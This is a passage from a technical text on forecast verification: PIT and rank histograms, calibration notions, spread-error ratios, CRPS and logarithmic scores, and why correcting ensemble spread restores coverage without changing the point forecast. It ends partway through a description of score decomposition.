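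The probability integral transform (PIT) is the equivalent of the rank for a full predictive distribution. It is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the outcome, $F(y)$. At Hope Airport the observed pressure fell at the 28th percentile of the EMOS distribution, so its PIT was 0.28. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a distribution gives a single value, such as zero rainfall, a positive probability, $F$ jumps at that value. When that value occurs, the evaluator uses a random point within the jump as the PIT.

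The shape of the histogram indicates what is wrong:

- A U shape usually means underdispersion, since too many outcomes land in the tails or outside the range.
- A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide.
- A slope means bias. If the forecasts run too high, the outcomes take low ranks and the bars on the left are the tallest.

A U shape can also come from biases that cancel. In the simulated world, a forecaster who issues $N(\mu+1,1)$ on half the days and $N(\mu-1,1)$ on the other half, at random, always has the right width and has zero average bias, yet each outer 5% of the histogram holds 13% of the outcomes. Pooling stations that run too warm with stations that run too cold has the same effect, so it is worth drawing separate histograms before concluding that an ensemble is too narrow. Observation errors can also produce a U shape. Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification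 II*, an ECMWF training course, points out that a perfect ensemble looks unreliable when compared with imperfect measurements. One solution is to add random noise of the same size as the measurement error to each member before the comparison.

Histograms with many bars are noisy. With 51 bars and 1,000 independent cases, each bar holds about 20 cases on average, and its count typically varies by 4 or 5 through chance. Gneiting and colleagues find that 10 or 20 bars are generally enough for a PIT histogram.

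The reliability index, which Kocsis and Baran use to rank forecasts, turns the histogram into one number. If $\rho_r$ is the share of outcomes with rank $r$, then

$$\text{RI}=\sum_{r=1}^{K+1}\left|\rho_r-\frac1{K+1}\right|$$

The index is zero for a flat histogram. For the raw Washington temperatures it must have been at least 0.76, since the two end bars together were 38 percentage points too high and the other four together were 38 points too low. The index measures how far the histogram is from flat but not its shape, so a sloped histogram and a U-shaped one can have the same value. It also depends on the number of ensemble members and test cases. With 1,000 independent cases, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated 50-member ensemble an index of about 0.18 and a perfectly calibrated five-member ensemble about 0.06. Index values are therefore comparable only between histograms with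 the same number of bars and cases.

### Comparing spread with error

Another test asks whether the ensemble's spread matches the size of its errors. Suppose the members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The outcome then differs from the centre of that distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean of $K$ members differs from it with variance $\sigma^2/K$. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum of the two:

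$$E\big[(y-\bar x)^2\big]=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}=\frac{K+1}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

For an ensemble of $K$ members, the evaluator multiplies the average ensemble variance, computed with $K-1$ in the denominator, by $(K+1)/K$ before comparing it with the mean squared error. With five members the factor is 1.2, so a perfect ensemble has an RMSE 9.5% larger than its spread and would look underdispersed without the adjustment. With 50 members the RMSE is only 1% larger.

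Average ensemble variance can match average squared error even if the ensemble is too narrow on some days and too wide on others. Leutbecher's course therefore groups the cases by ensemble variance and compares variance with squared error within each group. If the two rise together along the diagonal, a larger spread means a larger expected error. If the squared error is the same in every group, the spread does not indicate which days are more uncertain.

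This comparison has to use the error of the ensemble mean, since the outcomes themselves usually vary more. In the simulated world the ideal forecaster always issues a variance of 1, but the outcomes have a variance of 2 because $\mu$ also changes from day to day. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, use this case to show that even a perfect forecast can fail a naive check of its variance. Bias also adds to the squared error, so an apparent shortfall in spread may be partly due to bias that the evaluator has not removed.

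### From auto-calibration to a flat histogram

Auto-calibration is hard to check directly because a forecaster almost never issues the same distribution twice, so grouping identical forecasts leaves one outcome in each group. Weaker notions of calibration group the cases more coarsely. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, rank these notions from strongest to weakest, with neither threshold nor quantile calibration above the other.

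| Notion | Requirement | Informal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Outcomes that follow a forecast $F$ have the distribution $F$ | The user can take the whole distribution at face value |
| Isotonic calibration | The best recalibration that keeps lower forecasts lower and higher ones higher changes nothing | No correction that respects the order of the forecasts would help |
| Threshold calibration | When $F(t)=p$, the outcome is $t$ or less in a share $p$ of cases | A 30% chance of frost means frost on 30% of such nights |
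| Quantile calibration | When the forecast's $\alpha$-quantile is $q$, the $\alpha$-quantile of the outcomes is $q$ | When the stated 90th percentile is 20 degrees, 90% of outcomes are at or below 20 |
| Probabilistic calibration | The PIT values are uniform over all cases | Intervals have the right coverage on average |

Auto-calibration implies isotonic calibration, which implies both threshold and quantile calibration. Threshold calibration and quantile calibration each imply probabilistic calibration only under extra conditions, chiefly that the forecast distributions are smooth and cover the same range of values. Under those conditions, threshold and quantile calibration are also equivalent.

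An example from Gneiting and Resin, here with rain categories as labels, shows how much the weaker notions can miss. A forecaster issues three forecasts equally often:

| Forecast | Stated chance of dry / light / heavy | Actual frequency of dry / light / heavy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 40% / 10% |
| B | 25% / 50% / 25% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| C | 25% / 25% / 50% | 40% / 10% / 50% |

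The forecaster gives a 25% chance of heavy rain in both forecasts A and B. Heavy rain follows A 10% of the time and B 40% of the time, which averages to 25%. The stated chances of a dry day match the observed frequencies in the same way, so the forecasts are threshold calibrated. But a farmer who plans for a 25% risk of heavy rain faces a 40% risk whenever the forecast is B.

Checking for isotonic calibration reveals the error. The forecasts run from A, the driest, to C, the wettest, and the actual frequency of heavy rain rises in the same order, from 10% to 40% to 50%. Recalibration that preserves this order can therefore lower the forecast chance of heavy rain for A and raise it for B. Threshold calibration does not guarantee a flat PIT histogram either, because these forecasts assign probability to three discrete categories. Here, the second quarter of the histogram holds 20% of the cases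 and the third holds 30%.

### Forecasts that pass the histogram test

For smooth distributions, probabilistic calibration ensures correct coverage at every level. But forecasts can be probabilistically calibrated and still be wrong almost every day. The 2007 paper shows this with two more forecasters in the simulated world.

The "unfocused" forecaster knows $\mu$ but tosses a coin each day to choose between $N(\mu+1,1)$ and $N(\mu-1,1)$, then issues an even mixture of the chosen distribution and $N(\mu,1)$. The other forecaster, which Gneiting and colleagues adapt from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One forecasts half a unit too high, one forecasts half a unit too low, and one has the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The table gives the results over 10,000 simulated days.

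| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms are essentially flat. The unfocused forecaster's is flat because the errors after heads and after tails cancel. The forecast's median is half a unit too high after heads, so 69% of outcomes fall below it, and half a unit too low after tails, so only 31% do. These average to 50%. The cancellation is exact at every other percentile too. If $x$ is the $p$-quantile of the heads mixture, measured from $\mu$, then $x-1$ is the $p$-quantile of the tails mixture. The outcome falls below these with probabilities $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x-1)$, which average to $p$ by the definition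 of the heads mixture. For Hamill's forecaster the errors cancel only approximately. The two biased students produce a slight U shape and the third a hump, and together they shift the cumulative PIT distribution from uniform by at most 0.3 percentage points.

An evaluator can detect the fault by grouping cases according to the forecast. For example, when the unfocused forecaster's distribution is centred on 2, the outcomes average only about 1.6, because a $\mu$ of 1.5 is more common than a $\mu$ of 2.5. Gneiting and Resin plot such comparisons for means, quantiles and thresholds in reliability diagrams, where the unfocused forecaster's curves depart from the diagonal. The CRPS also reveals the fault, without grouping.

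### Average coverage and coverage on the day

Prediction intervals that achieve their claimed 90% coverage on average can still mislead people on important days. Suppose calm and stormy days are equally common, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 2 degrees on stormy ones. An interval of plus or minus 2.6 degrees every day covers about 99% of outcomes on calm days and 81% on stormy days, or 90% overall. Using plus or minus 1.6 degrees on calm days and 3.3 on stormy ones would give 90% coverage on both, with intervals about 6% narrower on average.

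The constant-width forecaster can even be auto-calibrated if nothing in its forecasts separates calm days from stormy ones. Calibration is always relative to some information, and auto-calibration uses only the information in the forecast. Tsyplakov therefore distinguishes it from the calibration of an ideal forecast, which is relative to everything the forecaster could have used. To find uneven coverage, an evaluator has to group cases by season, station, wind direction or some other variable from outside the forecast. The Washington EMOS forecasts for pressure had an almost constant width, so their overall coverage of 65.9% could be an average of higher coverage in some of these groups and lower coverage in others. Conformal prediction, which builds intervals from the errors of past cases, also guarantees only average coverage in its basic form.

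In the Stateline wind data, for example, the autoregressive method's 90% intervals covered 90.4% of the observations, but its large misses tended to come in clusters lasting up to five hours. The width of the intervals did not adjust when the winds became more volatile. A version that allowed for changing volatility made better forecasts.

The grouping variable must be something the forecaster could have known beforehand. Grouping by the outcome makes good forecasts look bad. For example, evaluating forecasts only on storms that happened tends to reward a forecaster who always predicts a storm. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and a forecaster correctly issues that distribution every day, the upper end of the 90% interval is 1.645, so the interval covers none of the highest 5% of outcomes. Leutbecher's course compares this forecaster with one who always issues $N(4,1)$. The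 second forecaster has a worse CRPS over 10,000 cases, 3.53 against 0.56, but looks better on the ten largest outcomes.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Maximising sharpness subject to calibration means preferring the calibrated forecast with the narrowest distributions. In their 2007 paper, Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that this is equivalent to looking for the ideal forecast.

Whether the conjecture holds depends on the notion of calibration. Probabilistic calibration is too weak, as an example in the same paper shows. Suppose stormy and calm days are equally common, and the outcome's true standard deviation is 4 degrees on stormy days and 1 degree on calm days. On stormy days, a forecaster issues an even mixture of two bell curves with the right centre and standard deviations of 4 and 2 degrees. On calm days, the standard deviations in the mixture are 2 and 1 degrees. The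 PIT histogram is exactly flat, but the forecaster is overconfident on stormy days and underconfident on calm days. The average variance of these forecasts is 6.25, against 8.5 for the ideal forecaster, so choosing the sharpest forecast with a flat histogram would mean picking the wrong one.

In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, Mitchell and Wallis (2011) objected to the argument for the principle. They found its simulated world unrealistic for time-series forecasting, and so a poor basis for claiming that existing calibration checks were inadequate. They defined complete calibration as PIT values that are both uniform and independent of each other, and argued that tests of one model against another can distinguish an ideal forecast from its rivals.

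Tsyplakov's comment on their paper defends the principle. Independence of the PIT values is too narrow a criterion, because forecasts several steps ahead have dependent PIT values even when they are ideal. A poor forecast can also satisfy it. Tsyplakov constructs a series that looks like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, although a scrambling rule makes each value largely predictable from the one before. A forecaster who issues $N(0,1)$ every time passes the usual PIT tests, but one who knew the rule could issue far narrower distributions.

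Tsyplakov also proves the conjecture for auto-calibrated forecasts. The idea is easy to follow with the two terms of the CRPS. Under auto-calibration the outcome is itself like a draw from the forecast, so the average distance from a draw to the outcome equals the average distance between two draws. Subtracting half of the second from the first, as the CRPS does, leaves

$$E[\text{CRPS}]=\tfrac12\,E|X-X'|$$

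where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The right-hand side depends only on how spread out the forecast is. For a bell curve it equals $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, which gives 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for climatology, close to the simulated 0.56 and 0.78. Among auto-calibrated forecasts, then, the sharpest has the best expected score. The ideal forecast has the best expected score of all forecasts based on the same information, so it is also the sharpest that is auto-calibrated.

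Tsyplakov concedes that the principle is hard to apply, since real forecasts are rarely if ever auto-calibrated, and that scores such as the CRPS already weigh calibration and sharpness together. Both points seem right. The principle explains why a narrow interval makes a forecast better only when its probabilities are sound, but it gives no rule for choosing between a slightly miscalibrated sharp forecast and a calibrated vague one. The CRPS can rank the two, and evaluators can split it to see how much of the score comes from miscalibration.

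### How uncertain an estimated coverage is

Coverage is a proportion, so for $n$ independent cases and true coverage $c$ its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 cases and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 0.95 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's measured coverage would fall between about 88% and 92% in 95 out of 100 such tests, so a result of 89% is no evidence of miscalibration.

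Correlated errors at neighbouring stations make the coverage estimate less certain than it would be if the cases were independent. Suppose a test uses $m$ stations a day, and hits at any two stations on the same day have a correlation of $\rho$, with no correlation between days. The standard error then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For 1,000 cases from 50 stations on 20 days, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error from 0.95 to 2.3 percentage points.

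The Washington test had about 157 pressure observations a day for 39 days. If they were independent, the standard error of coverage at the nominal 66.7% would be 0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, it would be about 2.5 points. The raw ensemble's 12.8-point shortfall is large under either assumption, but EMOS's 0.8-point shortfall could easily be chance.

At Stateline, forecasts came every hour and looked two hours ahead, so successive forecasts overlap. An ideal forecaster's hits could therefore be correlated only with those of the hour before or after, which can at most double the variance of the measured coverage. With 5,136 forecasts, the standard error is at most 0.6 percentage points. The regime-switching method's intervals covered 88.4% of observations, more than two and a half standard errors below the nominal 90%, so they were probably a little too narrow.

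Dependence also makes formal tests of a flat histogram unreliable, as Gneiting and colleagues warn. They instead compared the Stateline methods month by month, because they considered different months practically independent. The regime-switching method had a lower CRPS than the autoregressive one in all seven months, which would happen by chance once in 128 times if the two were equally good. In a course, Leutbecher takes the difference in score between two forecasts on each case and widens the confidence interval to allow for day-to-day correlation. Some days are harder to forecast whatever the method, and taking differences removes much of this shared variation.

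## Why widening the spread restores coverage but leaves the point forecast in place

For temperature in the Washington study, EMOS more than doubled the width of the bias-corrected intervals and raised their coverage from 31% to 69%, but barely changed the RMSE. The explanation rests on three premises:

1. The main fault of many raw ensembles is their spread.
2. The MAE and RMSE depend on the forecast only through its centre.
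3. A spread correction stretches the distribution about its centre, which stays where it was.

If all three premises hold, the correction changes the coverage without changing the point forecast. The premise about the MAE and RMSE is true by definition when the point forecast is the median or mean. The other two depend on the ensemble and the method, and each sometimes fails.

The stretch is easiest to see in member-by-member post-processing, which adjusts each member instead of fitting a curve. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) describes the corrected member as the sum of two terms. One is a bias-corrected ensemble mean, and the other is the member's distance from the raw mean $\bar x$, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$. With one coefficient on the mean, this is

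$$\tilde x_i=(a+b\,\bar x)+\gamma\,(x_i-\bar x)$$

The members' deviations from the ensemble mean sum to zero, so $\gamma$ drops out when the members are averaged, leaving a corrected mean of $a+b\bar x$. Only $a$ and $b$ can therefore change the RMSE, while $\gamma$ alone sets the width. EMOS likewise fits a normal distribution with one set of coefficients for the mean and another for the variance.

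### Why the spread is wrong more often than the centre

An ensemble has the right spread only if its members vary everything that is uncertain. Suppose the forecast error is a sum of independent parts, each averaging zero, so their variances add. If the members vary only the parts that make up half of the error variance, the spread ratio is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. If those parts make up a quarter, the ratio is 0.5. Leaving out a part always makes the ensemble too narrow, but it doesn't shift the centre on average. The omitted part still causes errors in individual forecasts, and correcting the mean can't remove them if nothing in the forecast predicts them.

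Forecasting centres try to represent the errors of their own models. Leutbecher, Ben Bouallegue and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in ensemble forecasting and verification methodologies at ECMWF*, describe a scheme that randomly perturbs the contribution of small-scale processes, such as clouds and turbulence, to each step of the forecast. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (2023) compares it with a newer scheme that produced substantially more spread. The spread in temperature near the ground was still somewhat too low with both.

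An ensemble's spread can be far too small. In *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*, calibration multiplied the spread of a temperature ensemble by about 4 at the start of the forecast, 2 at the next lead time and 1.2 further ahead. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) introduces a 16-member ensemble for very short-range radar forecasts whose spread was only about 0.43 times its error at every lead time.

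Part of the shortfall arises because a grid-box value is an average over many square kilometres, while a station reading comes from one spot. Zied Ben Bouallègue's ECMWF memorandum *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts* (2020) estimates this mismatch by comparing single stations in dense European networks with the average of all the stations in the surrounding square. For temperature and an 18 km box, the standard deviation of the mismatch is about 0.4 degrees plus 0.3 times the fourth root of the height difference, in metres, between the station and the model's ground. For a height difference of 100 metres, that comes to about 1.35 degrees. For wind, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the speed and is about 1.5 metres per second at a speed of 4 metres per second.

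The repeating part of the mismatch, such as cold nights in a valley, is bias. The rest changes from day to day and should be included in the ensemble spread. When Ben Bouallègue added a random draw from the fitted distribution to each ensemble member, the CRPS of one-day forecasts for summer 2018 improved by about 11% for temperature and 15% for wind. In five-day forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed 20 degrees, the probabilities became much more reliable, but the ensemble separated warm days from cooler ones only slightly better.

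The mismatch between grid-box averages and station readings matters most at short range. Suppose an ensemble is perfect for grid-box averages, and readings at a station vary around the box average with a standard deviation of 1 degree. On the first day, when the box average is uncertain by 1 degree, the spread ratio at the station is 0.71, and a nominal 90% interval covers 76% of the readings. A week ahead, when the box average is uncertain by 3 degrees, the ratio is 0.95 and the interval covers 88%.

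An ensemble's measured calibration can therefore depend on whether its forecasts are compared with a grid or with stations. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, built an AI ensemble that works directly from raw observations. On the grid, without any post-processing, its spread was 1.03 times its error after one day and 0.93 times after ten. At weather stations, its spread was slightly too narrow, and the outermost bars of its rank histogram held 6% to 8% of outcomes, compared with an expected 4%.

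### The effect of spread when errors are Gaussian

Suppose the errors of the point forecast are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecaster issues a normal distribution centred on the point forecast with standard deviation $s$, so $s$ is also the spread ratio. A nominal 90% interval extends $1.645s$ on either side of the point forecast and has coverage $2\Phi(1.645s)-1$.

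The expected CRPS follows from its two terms. A random draw from the forecast differs from the outcome by a normal variable with variance $1+s^2$, whose average size is $\sqrt{2(1+s^2)/\pi}$. Two draws from the forecast differ from each other with variance $2s^2$, and half the average size of that difference is $s/\sqrt\pi$. Subtracting gives

$$E[\text{CRPS}]=\sqrt{\frac{2(1+s^2)}{\pi}}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}$$

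The table also includes the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecast gave to the outcome. The table's last column shows how much worse this score is than at $s=1$, a difference of $\ln s+1/(2s^2)-1/2$. All the figures are calculated from these formulas, not measured.

| Spread ratio $s$ | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval | RMSE | MAE | CRPS | Excess logarithmic score |
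|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.64 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.610 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 2.30 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.579 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 3.29 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 97% | 4.28 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.06 |

Doubling the spread ratio from 0.5 to 1 raises coverage by 31 percentage points, lowers the CRPS by 7.5%, and leaves the RMSE and MAE unchanged. Cutting the RMSE by 7.5% would lower the CRPS by the same percentage if the spread ratio stayed fixed, because the CRPS is then proportional to the size of the errors.

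The CRPS is lowest at the correct spread, $s=1$, so it changes little near that point, while coverage of the 90% interval changes almost linearly. If the spread is wrong by a small fraction $\delta$, coverage moves by about $0.34\,\delta$, but the CRPS rises only by a fraction $\delta^2/4$. A 10% error in spread therefore moves coverage by about 3 points and the CRPS by about 0.25%. An evaluator who looks only at the CRPS could easily overlook an interval that is 10% too narrow.

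The logarithmic score penalizes forecasts that are too narrow far more heavily than the CRPS does. Halving the spread of a calibrated forecast raises the logarithmic score by 0.81, which means that the calibrated forecast gave the outcomes, on geometric average, about 2.2 times as much probability density. A spread 30% too small raises the score by 0.16, nearly three times the 0.06 for a spread 30% too large, whereas the CRPS rises by similar amounts in the two cases. Both scores are best at $s=1$, but the apparent gain from a correction depends heavily on which one is used.

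Widening can improve the CRPS by more than 7.5% when an ensemble is extremely narrow. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) turned an AI weather model that produces single forecasts into one that produces ensembles, then widened those ensembles by post-processing. The CRPS for temperature near the ground improved by up to 15%, with the largest gains where the ensemble had been narrowest. Under the Gaussian formula, widening alone can improve the CRPS by 15% only if the spread ratio started at about 0.3 or less.

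### Adding bias to the formula

The calculation above leaves out bias. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, derive a formula that includes it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the ensemble mean's error, $s$ the spread divided by $\varepsilon$, and $b$ the bias divided by $\varepsilon$. If these stay the same from case to case and everything is Gaussian, the expected CRPS is

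$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt\pi}\left[\sqrt{2+2s^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2+2s^2}\right)+\sqrt\pi\,b\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{2+2s^2}}\right)-s\right]$$

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of $\Phi$. Setting $b=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$ gives the formula behind the table. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, reach the same expression by another route, averaging the CRPS of a normal forecast over all possible outcomes.

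Leutbecher and Haiden use the formula to split a change in CRPS into three contributions. They first change the error variance, then the spread ratio and then the bias, and record how much the score changes at each step. Their article in the ECMWF newsletter, *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, applies this to an upgrade of the ECMWF model that generally improved the forecasts but worsened the CRPS for tropical temperature at a height of about 10 km by several per cent. The change in bias accounted for 86% of the deterioration, the increase in error variance for 14%, and the change in spread for less than 0.1%.

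The bias had changed by less than 0.1 degrees. This change had such a large effect because the bias was already about as large as the standard deviation of the error. With the right spread, raising $b$ from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.5% to the CRPS, but raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 adds more than 6%.

Real errors aren't exactly Gaussian, and some days are harder to forecast than others. In *Understanding changes of the continuous ranked probability score* (2020), Leutbecher and Haiden report that the approximation moderately overestimates the CRPS of ECMWF's forecasts, though its seasonal averages over large areas are within 10% of the actual values. Varying difficulty is probably one reason for the overestimate. Leung and colleagues show that when a reliable forecast's spread varies between cases, the ratio of CRPS to RMSE is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+h}$, where $h$ is the variance of the spread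 divided by its squared mean. If the standard deviation of the spread is 30% of its mean, the factor is 0.96.

### When the centre is the main fault

A biased ensemble can look too narrow even when its spread is right. Suppose the bias equals the standard deviation of the error and the spread ratio is 1. To restore coverage, the forecaster can either widen the distribution by 39% or remove the bias.

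| Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.835 |
| Widened by 39% | 90% | 4.57 | 1.41 | 0.809 |
| Bias removed | 90% | 3.29 | 1.00 | 0.564 |

Widening the spread and removing the bias both restore coverage, but only removing the bias improves the point forecast, by 29%. It also improves the CRPS about ten times as much as widening does. Because widening still lowers the CRPS a little, tuning a biased ensemble to that score makes it too wide.

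Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity of Ensemble Forecast Verification to Model Bias*, studied the China Meteorological Administration's 15-member regional ensemble. In July 2016 its three-day forecasts of temperature about 5.5 km up had an RMSE of 1.8 degrees and a spread of 0.95, which would usually be read as a severe lack of spread. They left the spread alone and subtracted from each member a running average of its past errors, with a memory of about 50 days. The RMSE was then 1.0 to 1.3 times the spread, depending on the lead time, and the share of outcomes outside the ensemble's range fell from 34% to close to the 12.5% expected of 15 members.

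Accuracy and coverage improved together here. The spread did not change, and even if the RMSE after three days was still 1.3 times the spread, it had fallen by nearly a third, to about 1.2 degrees. The same correction made little difference for wind near 10 km, which had little bias. The comparison probably makes the ensemble look better than it was, because Wang and colleagues took the model's own analysis as the truth. At ground stations, part of the shortfall in spread would probably have remained.

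Removing bias can improve calibration even if the spread shrinks. In *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction*, Inoue and Kawabata (2025) trained a neural network to correct each of the 51 members of the Japan Meteorological Agency's global ensemble and refine its grid from 40 km to 5 km. In tests over central Japan, the correction cut the RMSE by about 1.2 degrees and the spread by only 0.1 to 0.2 degrees, which brought the two closer together. By contrast, correcting each member separately narrowed the intervals of the Washington pressure forecasts far more than it reduced the RMSE.

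Forecasts that vary too much from day to day can also look underdispersed. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, revisit an idealised ensemble whose members vary twice as much as the real weather and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and with the outcome. By their equations, the spread is 0.63 and the RMSE of the ensemble mean is 1.0, in units of the outcomes' standard deviation. The rank histogram is U-shaped, so a forecaster would widen the ensemble. Adding random noise to the members flattens the histogram but leaves the RMSE at about 1.0.

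The right correction in this example halves each member's departure from the long-term average, which reduces both the spread and the RMSE to about 0.32. The ensemble needed only half its original spread, although it had seemed to need more. Widening it would have hidden a large slope error in the point forecast.

Dirkson and Buehner find a milder form of this problem in the Canadian global ensemble. In five-day summer forecasts of temperature at heights below one kilometre over the south-eastern United States, the members varied more from day to day than the real temperatures did. Once the average bias was removed, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was nearly flat, yet the ensemble still predicted unusual warmth too often.

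### When widening moves the point forecast

Stretching a skewed distribution about its mean leaves the mean unchanged but moves the median, because the median's distance from the mean grows by the same factor. Widening the distribution on a logarithmic scale can instead move the mean and leave the median unchanged. If the logarithm of river flow is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean flow is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the median, so doubling $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the mean by 46%. This changes the best forecast for RMSE, which is the mean, but not the best forecast for MAE, which is the median.

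Bounds have a similar effect. Take a bell curve for wind speed, cut off at zero, with its peak at 2 metres per second. With a scale parameter $\sigma$ (the standard deviation before the cut), the mean is

$$2+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(2/\sigma)}{\Phi(2/\sigma)}$$

Doubling $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 raises the mean from 2.06 to 2.58 metres per second, because the curve can spread upwards but not below zero. If the wider curve is correct, forecasting 2.58 instead of 2.06 lowers the RMSE by about 5%. Correcting the spread alone can therefore produce the kind of modest accuracy gain that comparisons usually credit to correcting the mean.

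Whether widening the spread changes the point forecast also depends on which point forecast the user needs. Someone who loses nine times as much from each unit of under-forecasting as from each unit of over-forecasting should plan for the 90th percentile. In the Gaussian case, correcting the spread ratio from 0.5 to 1 moves that percentile from 0.64 to 1.28 above the centre and cuts this user's expected loss by 21%. The RMSE and MAE of the central forecast don't change.

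The term RMSE can also mislead. Leung and colleagues use it for the typical error of the individual members, not of their mean, so it includes the spread. With unbiased errors, this RMSE is proportional to $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, where $s$ is the spread ratio, so correcting $s$ from 0.5 to 1 would increase it by 26%.

The claim that widening the spread leaves accuracy alone applies to statistical post-processing, not to the design of ensembles. Adding spread inside the model also changes the centre, since each perturbation alters how the simulated weather develops. In *Additive Model Perturbations*, the newer perturbation scheme lowered the RMSE of the mean temperature forecast at most times of day but made the afternoon forecasts worse. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) tests an AI model that generates its ensemble from random noise. Scaling the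 noise up or down shifted the ensemble mean, and the RMSE was lowest near the original noise level. Almeida and colleagues found that their ensemble's mean had an RMSE 11% lower on average than the single forecast of the model they started from, which they attribute to averaging over the members.

### Why percentage gains in coverage and RMSE are not comparable

Coverage has a known target, since a nominal 90% interval should contain 90% of outcomes however unpredictable the weather is. Even a forecast with no skill can meet this target, as climatology nearly did in Washington. The lowest achievable RMSE is above zero and depends on how predictable the outcome is from the available information, and nobody knows its exact value.

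For the Washington pressure forecasts, EMOS closed 94% of the gap between actual and target coverage and lowered the RMSE by 9%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is relative to the distance from the target and the second is relative to the full RMSE. If the lowest RMSE attainable with that ensemble was 2.4 millibars, going from 2.73 to 2.48 closed three-quarters of the RMSE gap. If it was 2.0 millibars, EMOS closed only a third. Either value is compatible with the published scores. The coverage gain also looks smaller as a rise from 53.9% to 65.9%, which is 12 percentage points, or a 22% increase.

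The Gaussian formula allows a fairer comparison by converting both improvements into the same unit. With the right spread and no bias, the CRPS should be the RMSE divided by $\sqrt\pi$. For EMOS that is 2.48 divided by 1.77, or 1.40 millibars, and the published CRPS is 1.39. The raw ensemble's CRPS of 1.61 corresponds to a spread ratio of about 0.61. Keeping that ratio but lowering the RMSE from 2.73 to 2.48 would reduce the CRPS to 1.46, and correcting the spread would then reduce it to 1.40. About two-thirds of the improvement in CRPS therefore came from the better centre.

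The split is reversed for coverage. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, intervals of constant width centred on the point forecast would cover 53% of observations for the raw ensemble, 57% with the better centre and the old width, and 66% with the better centre and the EMOS width. About two-thirds of the rise in coverage came from the wider intervals. These splits are approximate, because the raw ensemble's width varied from day to day and the calculation treats the loss from that variation as a lack of spread.

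## Splitting one score into calibration and discrimination

The estimate that two-thirds of the CRPS gain in Washington came from a better centre relied on treating the errors as Gaussian. A more general method, which doesn't need that assumption, divides a score into the part that recalibration could remove and the rest. It works for rain probabilities as well as for full predictive distributions.

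### Why one score cannot identify the improvement

A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the forecast they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

The best-known example is the Brier score for yes-or-no events, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and issues $p$, the expected score is $0.7(1-p)^2+0.3p^2$, which is lowest at $p=0.7$. The expected value of the absolute error $|p-y|$ is $0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$, so absolute error rewards exaggeration and is not proper. The CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, is strictly proper.

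A proper score combines calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell apart situations with different outcomes, in a single number. Suppose an event happens on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster says 50% every day and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 90% on 50 days, 35 of which have the event, and 10% on the other 50, 15 of which have it. This forecaster also gets 0.25. The first is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between days, while the second is badly overconfident but does separate the likelier days from the less likely ones.

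### Three scores and the differences between them

Murphy published the first split of this kind in 1973, for the Brier score. Arnold and colleagues restate it as a recipe that works with other scores too:

1. Score the original forecasts. Call the average $S$.
2. Recalibrate the forecasts against the outcomes and score them again, to get $S_C$.
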